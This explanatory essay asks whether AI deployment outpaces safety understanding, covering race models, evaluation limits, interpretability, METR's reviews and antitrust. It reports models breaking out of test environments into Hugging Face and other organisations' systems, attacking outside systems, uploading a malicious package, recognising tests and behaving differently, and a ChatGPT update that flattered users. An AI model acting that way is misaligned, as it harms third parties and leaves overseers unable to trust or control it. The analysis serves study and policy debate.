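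## Is deployment outpacing understanding?

Whether powerful AI arrives a few months earlier or later would matter less if developers could already tell which models were safe, but many say they can't. Critics and some AI company leaders complain that AI is going into use faster than anyone learns how it works. However, people have always used things they only partly understood, so the complaint needs to be more precise before evidence can support or contradict it.

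### What would count as understanding

An engineer can say how much weight a bridge will bear without knowing the position of every atom in the steel. The comparable standard for AI would be independently verifiable evidence that a model's chance of causing serious harm is below a stated level. Explaining how the model produces its answers is one way to get such evidence. Testing is another, if the model behaves the same way in use as in tests.

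Deployment is outpacing understanding if models gain dangerous abilities faster than developers find ways to limit the risk. If this were happening, testers would probably have less time with each model, old tests would stop distinguishing strong models from stronger ones, and serious faults would turn up late or by accident. Developers would also rely more on the argument that a model is too weak to do much damage, which stops being true as models improve.

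Deployment includes use inside the company that built the model. A lab can let a model write its code and run its experiments for months before releasing the model to customers.

### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, offered a simple explanation of why a developer might knowingly build an unsafe AI. In their model, *n* teams compete to finish first, and three other quantities matter:

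- Capability (*c*) is how good a team is at building AI. Each team draws a random number between 0 and µ, so a high µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
- Safety (*s*) is the level of precautions a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (total safety).
- Enmity (*e*) is how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

The team with the highest score wins:

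Score = capability − safety

The winner's AI then works with probability *s*. If it works, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*. If it fails, there is a disaster and everyone gets 0.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If the teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, each one chooses:

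Safety = µ ÷ (enmity × number of teams), up to a maximum of 1

If two teams have µ and enmity both equal to 1, neither gains anything from the other's success, so each team's expected payoff is its chance of winning multiplied by its own safety level.

| A's safety | B's safety | A's chance of winning | A's expected payoff | B's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
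| 0.8 | 1.0 | 68% | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 60% | 0.24 | 0.20 |

If both teams are completely safe, A can gain by cutting its safety to 0.8, and B then does better by copying A. The cuts continue until both teams reach 0.5, where the added risk of disaster from a further cut would outweigh the gain in speed. Each team's expected payoff is then half what it would have been if both had stayed safe, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

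The same formulas give the chance of disaster in other situations:

| Situation | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows its own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity reduced to 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams instead of two | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| µ raised to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, disaster is, surprisingly, least likely when no team knows how capable any team is. A leader who knows that a rival is close behind will cut precautions to stay in front. If everyone knows that the two teams' capabilities are 0.9 and 0.6, the leader's safety falls to 0.3, the size of the gap, and the chance of disaster is 70%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge.

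### Which assumptions create the danger

Much of the danger in the model comes from its assumption that the first team to finish wins everything. Companies that could share the prize would have less reason to cut corners. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model with a promise to give away a large part of any extreme profits, which makes losing less bad. The model also assumes that the race happens only once, so nobody can punish a careless rival in the next round, and that precautions always slow a team down. A company whose customers pay more for reliable products gives up less by taking precautions.

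Later models relax some of these assumptions. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the race takes many rounds, and a setback caused by carelessness hurts only the careless team. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a similar race and calculates scores for players who are always careful or always careless. Two careful players earn 59 points each. A careless player facing a careful one earns 121.6 if no disaster happens, so carelessness earns less on average than care once the chance of disaster exceeds about 51.5% (1 − 59 ÷ 121.6). But a careful player facing a careless one earns only 5.4, so if everyone else is already careless, a player earns more on average by joining them until the risk passes 92%.

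Between those two levels, each player does best by matching the other, so mutual care and mutual carelessness are both stable. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds the same kind of middle range in a game between two firms that can change speed at any time. Racing is the stable outcome when the hazard is low and the firms discount the future enough, while a high hazard rules it out. Faster safety progress makes a slower pace easier to sustain, but even very fast progress doesn't rule out racing.

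Knowing about rivals' capabilities can help in a game like this. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Fudenberg and Koh, who found that a slower pace is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden, presumably because a firm can't tell whether its rival is cheating. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite in their one-off race. Which result applies to AI companies depends on whether they are in a one-off race or a long contest where they can respond to one another. They have released many generations of models and watched each other closely, so the long contest seems the better description, at least until a company expects the next model to decide the contest.

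### Less time for harder tests

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check its o3 model. Testers of GPT-4 had six months in 2022 and 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into the work. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. That is partly reasonable, since software can now run overnight tests that once took a team weeks, but automated tests are worse at finding dangers that nobody thought to test for.

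Evaluators can lack precise measurements as well as time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In March 2026, METR had a limited period to examine an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. That range runs from a long day's work to more than a week's.

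The problem has continued with newer models. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI research were also getting harder to measure. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's report, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning that models now score too highly for the tests to tell them apart. Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap, unnoticed at the time, in one of its classifiers for chemical and biological misuse.

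### Looking inside the models

Interpretability could reduce the dependence on such tests. In April 2025 Amodei argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that nobody can stop AI progress but people can steer it, including by choosing the order in which they build things. He wanted a way to inspect a model's inner workings, like an MRI scan, before models became overwhelmingly powerful. Developers don't write a model's behaviour directly, so training could produce deception or a desire for power that nobody intended. Questioning the model might not reveal such a tendency if the model hid it, but a good enough scan could.

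Amodei hoped that interpretability would reliably detect most problems by 2027, but he thought extremely powerful AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027. On that timetable, the AI could arrive before the detection methods are ready.

Interpretability has made real progress. Anthropic used it in its safety checks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, after noticing that the model often seemed to recognise tests. When researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to that recognition, the model misbehaved somewhat more often, which ordinary testing would have missed. But three months later Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and towards narrower problems on which it could check its progress.

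No one yet has a complete way to examine an AI model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, and may recognise tests more often. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those benchmarks.

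### What METR made of Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic's August report concluded that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, up from "very low" in its previous report. METR checked that conclusion. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

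This is the strongest evidence that understanding is falling behind. Anthropic can't keep relying on capability limits for confidence in its models if those models become more capable every few months. If these limits are the main reason for confidence in July's models, Anthropic will need a different reason for a much stronger model.

The review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. After seeing examples missing from the public version, Jurkovic and colleagues concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

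METR has reached similar verdicts on the risk that automated research could speed up AI development faster than people can follow. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, accepts that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The threshold is of limited use as an early warning if experts are still debating four months later whether the models crossed it.

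Outsiders will find it hard to settle that debate. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster. That is a sensible precaution in a race, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. Cotra would like evaluators to publish as much evidence as they can, so that other scientists can check their reasoning and rival companies can copy safety methods that work. Evaluators can do this more easily without speeding up other developers if companies share how they monitor a model but not how they trained it.

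### Models that reached real systems

In July 2026 several OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems.

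Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives a fuller account and adds a fourth case. In all four, the same outside partner built the test and told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the real internet. The models were running without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on released products. In *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Stan (2026) recounts that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library and that an unreleased research model attacked outside systems.

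The models in these four incidents had false information about where they were, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, so it would be wrong to call the incidents escapes. However, Anthropic judged that the models had dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames its own operational security and two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both faults in earlier documentation but had not fixed them or foreseen where they would lead.

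The slow discovery is more worrying than the number of incidents. The fourth happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that also had internet access. A second search covered roughly 481 million, of which software flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. That search found no other case as serious. Four cases in 481 million transcripts is a poor estimate of how often a model would behave this way if it could reach the internet, because most of the transcripts probably came from models that couldn't.

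All of these incidents happened in tests, which are meant to find such problems. They are evidence about the risks of internal use, and delaying public release would not have prevented them. A company can delay a product launch and still face these risks if it gives the unreleased model broad access to the internet.

### Learning from gradual release

Defenders of early release say that laboratories can't predict everything millions of users will do, so releasing models in steps, with safeguards and close monitoring, lets them find faults while they are still small. In April 2025, for example, an OpenAI update made ChatGPT far too flattering. The company's tests had looked fine, although a few expert testers felt that something was off. Users noticed almost at once, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days.

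METR has also learned from public use. In its review of the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) said that weeks of public deployment without major incidents had raised its confidence. But a clean record is weaker evidence about rare disasters than about common faults. A standard rule for estimating rare events is:

Highest plausible rate (with 95% confidence) ≈ 3 ÷ number of uses without an incident

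After a million tasks without a disaster, the true rate could still be 3 in a million. If people then used the model for a billion similar tasks, that rate would produce 3,000 disasters. This estimate also assumes that later tasks resemble earlier ones and that somebody would notice a failure. Anthropic's classifier had a gap for eleven months while people were using its models.

Gradual release therefore works best for faults that users can see and developers can reverse, such as flattery. Helping someone build a biological weapon is not that kind of fault, and a model that behaves well until it has more power might pass every step. Developers also can't use gradual release to learn about a model that stays inside the company. Regular assessments of the whole company would cover that gap, and METR (2026) favours them over one-off checks when a company releases a model.

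### Whether safety research needs the newest models

A related defence is that researchers can't study the faults of powerful models until somebody builds them. Good evidence supports this. The agents that Chen and colleagues used for alignment research needed a capable Claude model, and a weak model could not have broken into a real company's systems, however recklessly it acted. Amodei adds that a careful company has far more influence on the industry if it is at the frontier. He calls this the "race to the top" in a reply reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

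The argument supports giving researchers access to strong models, but it doesn't require selling those models to the public or building the next one quickly. Existing models have plenty of faults that nobody can explain. If a lab stopped training for three months, its safety staff would still have enough to study, and the model would stay the same long enough for them to study it properly. A long halt would be different, because methods that work on today's models may fail on later ones.

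Nate Soares of MIRI, writing as So8res (2026) in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, objects to the race to the top on moral grounds. He isn't sure whether it is right to build a dangerous technology because others would build it less safely, but he thinks anyone who does so has a greater duty to change the circumstances that force the choice.

### Useful before anyone could explain it

The remaining defence of deploying AI before understanding it is that people have benefited from earlier technologies before anyone could explain them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for more than 70 years before John Vane explained how it reduces pain and inflammation, and engineers ran steam engines before physicists worked out thermodynamics. If people had waited for a full explanation, many would have suffered or stayed poor needlessly.

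This is a strong reply to anyone who wants a complete theory of a model before its release, but a weaker one to those who only want the risk limited. Doctors could trust aspirin in 1950 because it was the same substance they had given in 1900, and half a century of patients had shown them what it did. AI companies replace their models every few months, and part of each model's track record doesn't carry over to its replacement. Unlike aspirin, a model may also recognise when it is being tested and behave differently. Steam power is a mixed example, since boiler explosions killed many people before inspectors and engineering codes made boilers safer.

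There is a good case that deployment is outpacing understanding, because developers are losing the ability to measure their strongest models, and their best argument for safety depends on those models having limited abilities. The evidence doesn't show that the models now on sale are likely to cause a catastrophe, and METR's best guess is that July's models were unlikely to.

### What people inside the companies are asking for

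Many of the people building these models want more time. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They asked for the means to slow down, such as ways to verify an agreement, rather than an immediate halt.

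Amodei called for a slowdown in September, with support from Altman, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed laws that would require frontier labs to assess risks, allow outside testing and accept evaluators inside the companies. The laws would also let the government block dangerous training. He opposes a general pause, but suggests waiting 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, because AI might then start improving faster than people can check it.

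On November 24, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some thought the problem was fixable and others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe. Anthropic's own test incidents showed that it is right about this. A company that keeps a model for its own research could also pull further ahead while outsiders know less about what the model can do.

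We can't tell from Axios's sources what share of employees agree with them, and worried people have more reason to talk to a journalist. Executives' motives for calling for a slowdown are also unclear, since a leading company might gain from one. But employees who own shares stand to lose a good deal if their company can't release its best product, so their fears are harder to dismiss as self-interest.

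### Whether anything has slowed down

AI companies have delayed some development. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model in August after finding large advances in coding and hacking. On August 18 OpenAI announced that it would slow development while it overhauled its research and training systems, and *X-Risk Weekly* linked this decision to the Hugging Face break-in. Cotra reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some training to improve safety, and Anthropic put off training its next model by six weeks.

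The effect on public releases is harder to see. In August, Mowshowitz noted in *AI #181* that Astra had reached OpenAI's "critical" level for cybersecurity and was still on track for a wide release. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. Each might have come out sooner without the warnings. Companies rarely announce release dates far in advance, so outsiders can't measure a delay of a few weeks or tell a safety delay from an ordinary one.

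The effect on budgets is just as unclear, because no lab publishes the share of its computing power that goes to safety. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, listed actions by Anthropic that seem to conflict with Amodei's call for a slower pace. They include $500 billion of deals for computing power, heavy spending on automating AI research, and a new version of the company's safety policy that drops its promise to slow down alone if it can't show that the risk is acceptable. Amodei replied that the spending was ordinary business and began before his call, and that the policy needed more flexibility. He listed costly decisions the company had made, including delaying Mythos, filtering biological information aggressively and refusing to sell to Chinese companies.

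Both lists appear accurate, and both fit the racing model. A company in a race will accept some disadvantages for the sake of safety, but it will avoid a promise that binds only itself. The change to Anthropic's policy suggests that good values alone may not be enough.

The clearest change so far is that outside evaluators are starting to get continuing access much like an employee's. Amodei promised this in September, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started to receive it. The biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture are also working as evaluators.

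*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR acknowledges that some of its people have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with similar ties might have to give up the audit. METR's reviews have been more critical than this would suggest, which counts in its favour, but it can only report problems, whereas a bank inspector is backed by a regulator that can act on them.

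### The antitrust problem

A company that slows down alone may lose its place to a rival, so many supporters of a slower pace want companies to act together. American antitrust law makes that risky. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to delay better products closely resembles such an agreement.

Good intentions may not be much of a defence under antitrust law if AI companies agree to delay releases. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered the case of a professional society that had stopped its engineers from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous, and said that such arguments should be made to Congress. AI companies could try to argue that their case is different, because courts are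 often more lenient towards shared technical standards. A common rule for testing models would be easier to defend than an agreement not to release any before a certain date.

The first lawsuit over a slowdown came before the companies had any formal agreement. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal deal, the Associated Press reported. The subscribers will probably need to show more than similar statements, since it is generally legal for companies to follow a competitor's lead without an agreement. Even a weak case could make company lawyers nervous about letting safety teams at different companies talk to one another. Cotra says that sharing detailed safety information in private is already socially and legally difficult, so researchers mostly learn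 about their competitors' methods from published papers and reports.

Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks. Altman said safety work didn't have to wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the idea, and most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is understandable, because companies allowed to discuss delaying dangerous models could also use the talks to discuss prices. Antitrust law is also in tension with the advice of Armstrong and colleagues to merge competing teams, which would reduce the number of competitors in the race but leave customers with fewer choices.

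Legislation would avoid most of these difficulties. If Congress required every frontier lab to wait 60 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one, the companies would not need to agree among themselves. Foreign competitors would still be exempt unless their governments adopted a similar rule.
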